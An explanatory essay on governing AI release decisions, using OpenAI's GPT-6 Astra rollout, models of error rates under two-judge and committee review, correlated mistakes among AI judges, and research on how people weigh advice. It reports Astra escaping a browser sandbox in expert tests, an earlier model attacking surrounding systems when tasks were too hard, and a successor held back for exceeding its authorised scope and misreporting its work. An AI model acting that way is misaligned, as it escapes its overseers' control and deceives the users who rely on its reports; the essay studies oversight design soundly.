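# Separating Advice from Decision in the Oversight of AI

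## What it means to separate advice from decision

Separating advice from decision means dividing a choice between one party that assesses a proposal and makes a recommendation, and another whose decision takes effect. Many institutions work this way. Ethics committees review drug trials before researchers may run them, and company boards approve or refuse what managers propose. AI companies have built versions of this arrangement for the release decision, which is whether to deploy an AI model, inside the company or to the public, and on what conditions. An advisory body is a person, group or AI agent that makes non-binding recommendations. The principal decision-maker is the person or body whose decision stands unless someone with the power to stop or reverse it does so.

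### One release, from proposal to rollout

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model up to then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company tested it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have appeared in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become known in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it escaped a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI concluded that Astra had "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, a level it had never before assigned to a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers alignment evaluations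 by two outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

OpenAI held back parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra for several weeks while it added safeguards. In OpenAI's tests that tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that invited the model to attack the surrounding systems when its assigned task was too hard, Sol did so 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI announced on September 1 that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The first customers got access two days later, with other paying users to follow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

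*Path to Astra* does not name who advised on this release or who decided it. The written procedure for advice and decision is in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Staff compile one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that reviews evidence on severe risks, reads both. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can then review the decision and require information about it, and the board may reverse it. The framework adds, "for the avoidance of doubt", that OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the SAG taking part.

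### Fama and Jensen's four steps

The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided an organisation's decisions into four steps. Initiation is making proposals, ratification is choosing which ones to carry out, and implementation is carrying them out. Monitoring is measuring how well the people who made and executed the decision performed, and rewarding them accordingly. They grouped initiation and implementation as "decision management", because the same people usually do both, and called ratification and monitoring "decision control".

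In the Astra case, the teams that built the model and wanted to ship it initiated the decision to release it, the chief executive ratified the decision, and the teams that opened access to customers implemented it. Monitoring in Fama and Jensen's sense would be the board assessing whether the people who approved Astra had judged well, and setting their pay or tenure accordingly. OpenAI's automatic monitors, which track Astra's behaviour in use, belong to implementation because they check the model rather than the judgement of the people who approved it.

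The argument for separating the management of a decision from its control starts with who bears the consequences. Most people connected with a firm receive a fixed or pre-agreed payment. The remaining profit or loss goes to the residual claimants, who in a large company are the shareholders. Managers who propose and execute decisions often bear only a small share of that profit or loss, so they can gain from choices that cost the shareholders money. If they also approve their own proposals and evaluate their own results, little prevents them from making such choices. Separation means that no individual has exclusive rights of management and control over the same decision. A manager may still propose one project and evaluate a colleague's. Fama and Jensen give an example from auditing, where the standard advice is that a clerk who bills customers should not also receive or record their payments.

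They did not think separation was always worthwhile. Where the knowledge that matters sits with one or two people, as in many small firms, it is more efficient to let those people propose, approve and execute, and to make them the owners, so that their bad decisions cost them their own money. The drawbacks are that the firm must choose its decision-makers partly for their wealth and willingness to bear risk, and that the owners cannot spread their risk. In a large organisation the knowledge is scattered and hard to pass on, so it makes sense for those close to the work to propose and for others to ratify. The evidence for this is a pattern among the organisations that survive. Corporations, large partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits all tend to have some kind of board at the top with power to ratify, monitor and dismiss. This pattern is suggestive, but it does not measure whether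 the boards' decisions were any better.

Advice is not one of Fama and Jensen's four steps. A body that advises on AI releases informs ratification but does not perform it, so a chief executive who sets the release plan, hears advice on it and then approves it still holds both management and control. In OpenAI's procedure, the separation Fama and Jensen had in mind is between the chief executive and the board. A company could carefully separate the SAG's role from the chief executive's without separating management from control.

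The other change is in who needs protection. Fama and Jensen wanted to protect residual claimants, but a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers harms people who have no claim on the company, and its release might be very profitable for those who do. Making the decision-maker an owner does not protect these outsiders, and may make things worse. A board that looks after shareholders alone will protect them only as far as it fears lawsuits and lost reputation. Control has to lie with someone whose job includes looking after outsiders' interests. At OpenAI, the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit foundation's board, and the OpenAI Foundation describes the committee's remit as safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the business.

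### The ladder of powers

A body that reviews other people's decisions may have powers ranging from a chance to comment to the right to impose its own choice. The list below runs roughly from the weakest power to the strongest.

| Power | What the reviewing body can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | Give an opinion when the decision-maker asks for one | A chief executive asks a virologist whether a model's answers could help someone make a pathogen |
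| Mandatory consultation | Give an opinion before every decision of a certain kind | No model goes out until the safety group has reported, for or against |
| Duty to answer in writing | Obtain written reasons from a decision-maker who departs from the advice | The chief executive releases the model anyway and sends the group a memo explaining why |
| Delay | Postpone a decision for a set time or until a condition holds | The group holds a release for two weeks while testers repeat an experiment |
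| Veto | Stop a proposal, without putting another in its place | An ethics committee refuses a drug trial, and the researchers must redesign it or give up |
| Reversal | Undo a decision already taken | A board withdraws a model that the chief executive has released |
| Replacement authority | Substitute its own choice for the one proposed | A board orders a release to vetted customers in place of a public launch |

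Real bodies often fall between two rungs. The SAG must receive reports before each release that the framework covers, as in mandatory consultation, but the leadership can decide without it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, "as informed by recommendations" from the SAG. This is a duty to give reasons, but the company could fulfil it without replying to the group's objections. OpenAI's board is at the top of the ladder because the *Preparedness Framework* allows it to "mandate a revised course of action" as well as reverse decisions.

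Timing also makes the ranking loose. A one-month delay may have the same effect as a veto if a rival will have launched by then and the proposal no longer serves its purpose. Reversal is stronger than a veto in principle, but it can come too late. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, cannot recall the copies. Replacement authority goes beyond review, because a board that regularly substitutes its own choice has become the main decision-maker, and someone else would then have to check the board.

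The powers also differ in which mistakes they can correct. Delay and veto can only block action, so a body with only those powers can stop a bad release but can't push through a good one that the chief executive has turned down. A higher body with reversal or replacement authority can correct both kinds of mistake.

### False approval and false rejection

A false approval lets through a proposal that the decision-maker should have stopped, such as one to release a model that goes on to help criminals break into banks. A false rejection stops or delays a proposal that should have gone ahead, such as one to release a harmless model that would have helped banks' engineers find security holes before criminals did.

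Suppose a chief executive decides alone which releases go ahead, and the company then adds a committee that must also consent to each one. Only releases that both accept now go ahead, so the committee can reduce the number of releases but never increase it. Blocking bad releases reduces false approvals, while blocking good ones adds false rejections, and the committee cannot revive good proposals that the chief executive refused. If either party's consent is enough instead, false rejections fall and false approvals rise. All this assumes that the chief executive judges as strictly as before, which may not hold once the chief executive can rely on the committee.

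The trade-off exists even with only one judge. Some safe models do badly on tests and some dangerous ones do well, so a company that raises its pass mark will catch more of the dangerous models but also hold up more of the safe ones.

Reducing one of these errors often increases the other, but it doesn't have to. Better tests can reduce both. So can a reviewer who sends a proposal back with conditions, because a release that was too dangerous in its first form may be acceptable in its second. OpenAI changed its release of Astra in this way, at first limiting the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, rather than dropping the model or releasing it unchanged. This did not eliminate false rejections. OpenAI warned that the new safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending their own systems.

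The two errors also differ in how easy they are to detect. Later that September, OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users, though it was less prone to laziness than earlier models. The decision may well have been right, but if it was a false rejection, the public has almost no way to find out, because a model that nobody outside the company used leaves no record of whether it would have caused harm. The damage from a false approval, by contrast, tends to reveal it. Anyone who counts a safety body's mistakes from public events will therefore undercount false rejections. Even so, where the harm would be severe and permanent, a company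 could reasonably accept many false rejections to avoid one false approval.

### Three purposes that need different structures

People who favour separating advice from decision often want different things from it. One is to catch mistakes, since an honest decision-maker may still misread a test result and a second reader might notice. For this the adviser needs competence, time, and a way of looking at the evidence that differs from the decision-maker's. Formal power matters less, because an honest decision-maker who learns of a mistake will want to correct it.

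Checking a decision-maker who has a conflict of interest is a different problem, and the one Fama and Jensen wrote about. Here the chief executive may understand the risk well and still prefer to take it, because the company gets the revenue and much of the harm would fall on others. A second opinion about the risk does not help in that case. The reviewing body needs power over the outcome, members who do not owe their positions to the person they check, and information that does not pass through that person.

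Caputo (2024), a legal researcher at Oxford, found in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that OpenAI's structure fell short on this test. The paper describes an earlier version of the framework, in which a Preparedness team ran the tests and reported to the SAG. The chief executive appointed the SAG's members, nothing protected them from removal, and the board depended on these same groups for the information it needed to overrule the chief executive. OpenAI has since dissolved the Preparedness team and moved its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The central worry still applies to the 2025 text, under which the leadership appoints the SAG's members and its chair for one-year terms. The SSC's information has also come partly from the people it oversees. When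 OpenAI made the SSC an independent board committee in 2024, it planned for company leadership to brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases.

Caputo's objection is serious for the second purpose and much weaker for the first. Able specialists whom the chief executive picked, and can replace next year, may be very good at finding errors in a safeguards report, perhaps better than an independent board of eminent outsiders who meet a few times a year and have never run an evaluation. But those outsiders could miss an error in the report and still hold firm against a chief executive bent on release. Caputo also conceded that each point of friction added by independence takes effort away from delivering the benefits of AI.

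The remaining purpose is to make someone answerable, so that after a decision it is clear who made it, why, and to whom that person must account for it. This purpose can conflict with the others. A chief executive who decides alone and signs the decision is easy to hold to account but may catch no mistakes. Adding an advisory group, a committee with a veto and a board that can reverse decisions may well reduce errors, but it also gives each participant someone else to blame when an error gets through.

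Answerability also raises the question of who is owed the account, and inside a company the chain of accountability stops at the board. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI a fair amount of credit for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but objected that a private company should not decide whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. OpenAI's internal checks could have worked perfectly, with sound tests and leaders willing to give up an October launch, and Jackson's objection would be the same.

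## How a second judgement changes the rate of error

Requiring a second approval lowers false approvals and raises false rejections. The size of both effects depends on how good the judges are and how often they go wrong on the same cases. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) built a simple model of this in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. Judges look at a stream of good and bad projects and can tell them apart better than chance but not perfectly. In a hierarchy, the second judge sees only the projects that the first has approved, and a project goes ahead only if both accept it. In a polyarchy, a project that one judge rejects goes to the other, and it goes ahead if either accepts it. Sah and Stiglitz were thinking of whole economies. Their hierarchy represents a bureaucracy in which a plan must pass every office, and their polyarchy represents a market in which an inventor rejected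 by one firm can try the next.

Suppose two judges each approve 90% of safe releases and 20% of unsafe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, the pair lets through 4% of unsafe releases (0.2 × 0.2) and wrongly blocks 19% of safe ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If one approval is enough, a release is blocked only when both judges reject it, so the pair lets through 36% of unsafe releases (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) and wrongly blocks 1% of safe ones (0.1 × 0.1).

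| Whose approval a release needs | False approvals (share of unsafe releases) | False rejections (share of safe releases) |
|---|---|---|
| One judge's | 20% | 10% |
| Both judges' | 4% | 19% |
| Either judge's | 36% | 1% |

Sah and Stiglitz (1985) showed in the working-paper version that the direction of these changes does not depend on the numbers or on where one draws the line between good and bad projects. They also noted that giving each judge a veto is the same as requiring both to approve. The middle row of the table therefore describes a chief executive who proposes to release a model and a committee that can stop it.

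The table assumes that a judge is equally strict whether working alone or with another judge. The working paper drops this assumption and lets each judge choose a threshold for how good the evidence must look before they approve a project. When the two judges in a hierarchy use the same threshold, the most profitable threshold is lower than in a polyarchy, because each judge in a hierarchy knows that the other is also checking.

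Relaxing somewhat in this way is a sensible use of a second judge. Suppose the evidence follows a bell curve and both judges relax until each approves 95% of safe releases and 32% of unsafe ones. Requiring both approvals then gives about 10% false approvals and 10% false rejections, which halves the false approvals of one strict judge without adding false rejections. But if each judge overestimates how carefully the other is reading, they could easily relax until each approves 98% of safe releases and 47% of unsafe ones. False approvals would then rise to 22%, and the company would have been safer with one strict judge.

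### Judges who share mistakes

Two judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attributes this to common causes, because people who judge the same case usually share evidence, concepts and methods. A misleading piece of evidence tends to mislead all of them. If the staff reports that go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group leave out a dangerous capability, the group and the chief executive will probably both miss it.

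The correlation between two judges' decisions, written ρ, measures this. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always decide alike. For two judges who each approve a certain kind of release with probability p,

P(both approve) = p² + ρp(1−p).

The p² term is what uncorrelated judges would produce, and the other term is the extra agreement from correlation. The formula applies separately to safe and unsafe releases. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) gives a more general version of the formula, in which the judges' approval rates may differ.

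At ρ = 0.5, both judges approve an unsafe release with probability 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. They both approve a safe one with probability 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 85.5%, so false rejections are 14.5%. Both error rates are halfway between those of one judge and those of two independent judges, so the second judge catches half as many of the first judge's wrong approvals as an independent judge would, but also adds half as many false rejections.

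### An adviser whom the decision-maker can ignore

An adviser without a veto can only object. Suppose a chief executive and an adviser judge each release independently. When the adviser objects to a release that the chief executive wants to approve, the chief executive gives way with probability y. A release can go ahead in two ways. Both may approve it, with probability p², or the chief executive may approve it, hear an objection and carry on regardless, with probability p(1−p)(1−y). Adding these gives

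P(release) = p² + (1−y)p(1−p).

This is the formula for correlated judges with 1−y in place of ρ. An adviser whom the chief executive ignores half the time produces 12% false approvals and 14.5% false rejections, the same as a veto-holder with a correlation of 0.5. A company that wants more from its safety group could therefore gain as much by listening to it more often as by making its judgement more independent.

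The two weaknesses also compound. If the adviser's judgement has correlation ρ with the chief executive's, the error rates are those of a veto-holder with correlation 1 − y(1−ρ). For an adviser who shares half the chief executive's errors and whose objections count half the time, that correlation is 0.75. False approvals are then 16% and false rejections 12.25%, so three quarters of the second judge's effect is lost.

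All this assumes that the chief executive accepts mistaken objections as often as sound ones. One who accepts 80% of the objections to unsafe releases and only 20% of those to safe ones would do better, with 7.2% false approvals and 11.8% false rejections. Many companies would prefer this to the veto's 4% and 19%. A chief executive under commercial pressure might do the opposite, accepting objections to minor products and overriding the adviser on the most capable and lucrative models, which may also be the most dangerous. If the chief executive accepts only 20% of the objections to unsafe releases and 80% of those to safe ones, false approvals are 16.8% and false rejections 17.2%. Advice then leads to far more false approvals than a veto and only slightly fewer false rejections. Which case is more realistic depends partly on why people discount advice in general.

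### When a second approval pays

Let u be the share of proposals that are unsafe, A the cost of a false approval and R the cost of a false rejection. In the running example, a second required approval stops 16% of the unsafe releases, because false approvals fall from 20% to 4%. It also blocks another 9% of the safe ones. It pays if

u × 0.16 × A > (1−u) × 0.09 × R.

The values of p(1−p) for unsafe and safe releases are 0.16 and 0.09. If half of all proposals are unsafe, the second approval is worthwhile as long as a false approval is at least 0.56 times as bad as a false rejection. If one in ten is unsafe, a false approval must be about 5 times as bad, and if one in a hundred is, about 56 times. A ratio of 56 seems easy to reach for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but not for a slightly better spelling checker.

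Sah and Stiglitz explain the condition by supposing that two judges review every project and looking at the cases where they disagree, since the choice of rule matters only there. In the example, the judges split on 32% of unsafe releases and 18% of safe ones. If one proposal in ten is unsafe, about one in six of the split cases is unsafe. Requiring both approvals blocks all the split cases, which is right if stopping one unsafe release is worth losing five safe ones. Otherwise, the company should let either judge approve. Relying on one judge is never the best of the three rules unless the second review is expensive.

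A second review often has a cost, since it takes staff and time, and correlation between the judges' errors can then affect whether the review is worthwhile. Shared errors shrink both sides of the inequality in the same proportion, so they do not change whether a free second approval is worthwhile, provided that ρ is the same for safe and unsafe releases. But they also shrink the gain, which may then be too small to cover the cost of a review. Suppose one proposal in ten is unsafe and a false approval costs 20 times as much as a false rejection. An independent second judge then saves, per proposal, about 0.24 times the cost of a false rejection, and one with a correlation of 0.5 saves about 0.12. If a review costs 0.15 on the same scale, it is worth having from the independent judge but not from the other. An independent adviser whom the company ignores half the time also saves only about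 0.12, so paying 0.15 for every review is not worthwhile.

When judges' standards are fixed, the case for a second approval grows stronger as the share of unsafe proposals rises. But judges who face many bad proposals tend to become stricter on their own. If each judge approves only 60% of safe releases and 3% of unsafe ones, requiring a second approval stops few extra unsafe releases and many safe ones. If one proposal in ten is unsafe, this is justified only when a false approval does at least about 74 times as much harm as a false rejection. Sah and Stiglitz found that the result for fixed judges reversed in a case with equal gains and losses where judges chose their own thresholds. When fewer than half the projects were good, letting either judge approve was more profitable than requiring both to, because it gave good projects a second chance after a strict judge had rejected them. An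 AI company whose first reviewer is already very cautious should therefore consider carefully whether to add another of the same kind.

### Committees

With two judges, any rule for settling disagreements favours either false approvals or false rejections, but three judges can decide by majority vote. If approval requires at least two of the three votes and the judges' mistakes are unrelated, the example gives 10.4% false approvals and 2.8% false rejections, both lower than a single judge's rates.

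*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines how many approvals a committee should require. The best number depends on the share of good projects, the losses from false approvals and false rejections, and the judges' error rates. A simple majority is best only under particular conditions. With three judges like those in the example and one unsafe proposal in ten, two approvals are best if the loss from a false approval is between 0.6 and 23 times the loss from a false rejection. Above that range, the committee should require unanimous approval, which would let through 0.8% of unsafe proposals and reject 27% of safe ones. If the ratio exceeds about 820, even three approvals are not enough evidence of safety, and the company should release nothing until it has better judges or better tests.

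A committee also requires more evaluations than a hierarchy with the same rule, because every member evaluates every proposal, while the second judge in a hierarchy sees only those the first approved. The difference is small when most proposals are safe. In the example, the second judge still reviews 83% of proposals if one in ten is unsafe, but only 27% if nine in ten are.

The hope that many judges will be better than a few goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a group that decides between two options by majority vote. If all members are equally likely to be right, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and their votes are independent, then a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to be right, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. Nine judges like those in the example would have a false approval rate of 2% and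 a false rejection rate of 0.1%.

*Jury Theorems* calls the theorem's promise of certainty untenable, because some cases come with evidence that would mislead almost any juror. If the evidence misleads everybody in 5% of cases, even a jury of a million will be wrong in those cases. According to Kaniovski, Ladha (1992) found that both parts of the theorem still hold if the average correlation between jurors' votes stays below a certain limit, which gets lower as the jury grows.

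The harm done by a given correlation depends on its pattern. Suppose three judges decide by majority, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. If all three follow the same cue and vote alike half the time, and otherwise judge independently, the majority makes 15% false approvals and 6% false rejections, which is still better than one judge. But the same pairwise correlation can also arise when two judges often go wrong together while the third is right. Under a distribution of this kind that Kaniovski analyses, the majority makes 25% false approvals and 14% false rejections. Both rates are worse than one judge's, because the mistaken pair often outvotes the judge who is right. In this case, a rule that lets one well-informed objector stop a release would be much better than majority voting at keeping out unsafe models, though it would also block more safe ones.

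### How often AI models make the same mistakes

A second AI model costs little to run as a second judge, and companies already use models to grade and check one another's work. How useful this is depends on the correlation between the models' errors, which researchers have measured in several ways.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It covers the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions it was 42%, against 13%. Twenty models also rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their ratings differed from human ratings in similar ways.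 In all three datasets, more accurate models had more similar errors.

The 60% figure cannot be used as ρ in the formula above. It measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, while ρ also depends on whether they are wrong about the same questions. Two judges who both wrongly approve a release have agreed by definition. But the study does show how shared mistakes lead to false approvals. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right whenever they matched its own.

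Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found this leniency when models answered in their own words. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions, and nine models judge the answers without seeing the solutions. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to calculate how similar each judge was to each model it judged. Their measure takes the agreement between two models, including agreement on particular wrong answers, and subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies.

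Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves. This was partly justified because the similar models were often more accurate, but similarity and score were still correlated after controlling for accuracy, at 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice versions, by 51% to 41%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, for reasons that are still unclear.

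In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, k/(1+(k−1)ρ) for k judges, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges cannot raise the figure above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The majority of the nine was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error profiles would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs.

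Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on picking the better of two answers. On 400 pairs from a benchmark called RewardBench, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. When one was wrong, another was wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate for independent judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60. Five much weaker open models, each asked in two ways, made a panel of ten judges whose errors had a correlation of only about 0.2. For forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 questions. Human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, and different questions could account for some of the gap.

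Some of the correlation among strong models may come from faulty tests. If 3% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, judges whose true error rate is 5% and whose errors are independent will still show a correlation of about 0.33, because nearly all of them will be marked wrong on the mislabelled items. Hossain and colleagues flipped some labels at random and found that it made little difference, but they tested this on the weaker judges, who make so many real errors that a few wrong labels have little effect on the correlation. Shared difficulty also explains some of the correlation. When they adjusted for which items were generally hard for the leading models, the average correlation between pairs of these models on RewardBench fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. This lower figure should give little comfort to a company choosing a second judge, since it needs the most help with hard cases.

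Using a second model from another company may or may not reduce shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues found no real difference on RewardBench, where the correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. Individual pairs can vary widely. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of just 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, and an average of 0.90 among eight other models. It seems wiser to test a particular pair on the intended task than to assume that models from different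 companies will make different mistakes.

Panels of models often fail to beat their best member. On a second set of Kohli's items, the panel scored 78% and the best judge 84%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The best three-model panel in *SLMJury* (2026) beat the best judge by 0.06 percentage points. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat every individual judge. Panels fail partly because their judges are correlated, and partly because a majority vote lets several mediocre judges overrule a good one. Requiring a second approval differs from a majority vote because either judge can block a release, and it has some effect even when the judges are strongly correlated. The table below applies some of the measured correlations to the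 running example, with two judges who each approve 90% of safe releases and 20% of unsafe ones.

| Source of the correlation | ρ | False approvals | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model paired with a weaker open one, on RewardBench (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 5% | 18% |
| Models from different families, on product data (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 9% | 16% |
| Nine models, on sentence pairs (Kohli) | 0.39 | 10% | 15% |
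| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on RewardBench (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 13% | 14% |

These figures are illustrative, since none of the tasks resembles deciding whether to release an AI model. The top row also makes the weaker model look better than it is by assuming that it judges as well as its partner. The open models in that comparison were right only about 66% of the time. A second judge that approves 66% of safe releases and 34% of unsafe ones, with errors unrelated to the first judge's, would reduce false approvals to 7% but raise false rejections to 41%. A company that would rather reject many safe releases than approve one unsafe one might accept that. Most companies would do better with a strong second model, despite the mistakes it shares with the first.

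## How decision-makers use advice, and how advisers shape it

The error rates for an adviser without a veto depended on how often the chief executive gives way to an objection, a number that the formulas took as given. Psychologists have been measuring something close to it since the 1990s. In their standard experiment, a participant called the judge estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the adviser that the judge moves:

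weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Suppose a chief executive puts the risk that a release will lead to a serious cyberattack at 2%, the safety group puts it at 10%, and the chief executive settles on 4%. The chief executive has moved 2 of the 8 percentage points toward the safety group's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 0.25. If the company refuses any release with a risk above 5%, this one goes ahead. Had the chief executive weighted both opinions equally, the estimate would have been 6% and the company would have refused the release.

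### How much weight people give to advice

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 undergraduates for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, with their own answer and one from a randomly chosen earlier participant, and gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average, which gave them a reason to use the advice well. The average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. Even so, the advice reduced the average error from 56 years to 45.

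The students and their advisers were about equally accurate, so a weight near 0.5 would have been sensible. If two people's errors are independent, equally large on average and as likely to be too high as too low, giving the advice a weight of w reduces the expected squared error by a fraction 2w(1−w). A weight of 0.25 reduces it by 37.5%, which is three quarters of the 50% reduction from the best weight, 0.5. In Yaniv's data, too, the students lost little accuracy by giving advice too little weight. The ideal average weight, calculated from the true dates, was 0.44, but raising the students' weights by 0.17 to reach that average would have reduced their remaining error by only 3 to 6%.

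If the two people's errors have correlation ρ, the reduction becomes 2w(1−w)(1−ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the reduction for any weight w.

Discounting advice sacrifices more accuracy when the adviser knows more than the judge. Suppose the safety group's expected squared error is a quarter of the chief executive's. The best weight on the group's advice is then 0.8, which reduces the chief executive's squared error by 80%, while a weight of 0.25 reduces it by only 42%. With a bad adviser, discounting limits the harm. A weight of 0.5 makes the judge less accurate once the adviser's squared error is more than three times the judge's, but a weight of 0.25 still helps until the ratio reaches seven. *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* explores the similar idea that some discounting makes sense for people whose advisers are sometimes careless or deliberately misleading.

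An average weight can also hide different habits. In Yaniv's study, 58% of individual answers gave the advice a weight of about 0.3 or less, and 22% gave it 0.7 or more. A judge who ignores the adviser three times out of four and copies the adviser's answer the fourth time has an average weight of 0.25. But if the two are equally accurate and the judge chooses at random when to copy, the advice brings no benefit, because no errors cancel out. When people disagree on a yes-or-no decision, they have to choose one answer or the other, so it matters which objections a chief executive accepts as well as how many.

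Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*, reviewed the early research and proposed a framework of factors that affect the use of advice, including the decision-maker's confidence, what the decision-maker knows about the adviser, and the type of task. They thought a meta-analysis would be worthwhile once there were enough studies. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) published one, *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, covering 129 datasets and 17,296 participants. The average weight given to advice was 0.39. It was 0.48 when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested high quality, 0.37 when the description was neutral, and 0.32 when it suggested low quality. Some studies that found low weights appear to have gone unpublished, so the true averages may be somewhat lower.

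For advice between equals, a weight of 0.39 loses little, since it reduces squared error by 48% out of a possible 50%. The weight of 0.48 for high-quality advisers is more troubling. In the example of the safety group that is much more accurate than the chief executive, it reduces squared error by 67% out of a possible 80%. Judges also had to rely on descriptions of the advisers, which may not match the quality of the advice.

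### When advice carries least weight

Yaniv ran a second study with 48 people, in which the computer selected advice that was near the participant's own answer, far from it or in between. The half who knew more history gave near advice a weight of 0.33 and far advice 0.17, while the other half gave far advice about 0.49. Knowledgeable people have some reason to discount far advice, because an estimate far from theirs is more likely to be wrong. But a well-informed and confident chief executive may therefore give the least weight to a safety group's most alarming warnings.

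Yaniv thought that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but can only guess at the adviser's. If this is right, a safety group that sets out its evidence should have more influence than one that submits only a risk rating. Yaniv considered pride and commitment to past decisions less likely explanations, because the participants answered in private, earned money for accuracy and had nobody to justify themselves to. A chief executive who has promised investors a launch date does have a commitment to defend, and may discount advice more than these students did.

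An adviser's reputation also affects how decision-makers use advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured the weight judges gave to advice in three studies and their willingness to pay for it in a fourth. Judges formed opinions of their advisers quickly, and advisers seemed to lose a good reputation more easily than they gained one. This is a problem for advisers who warn of unlikely disasters. If a safety group correctly puts the risk of serious harm at 10% for each of ten releases and the company goes ahead with all of them, about nine will probably cause no serious harm. A chief executive who judges advice by outcomes will then think the group was wrong about those nine.

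People also take advice for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, found that even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. The paper's subtitle mentions another motive, sharing responsibility. A chief executive may consult a safety group partly to share the blame if things go wrong. That is a poor reason to have such a group, but consulting it might still lead to better decisions.

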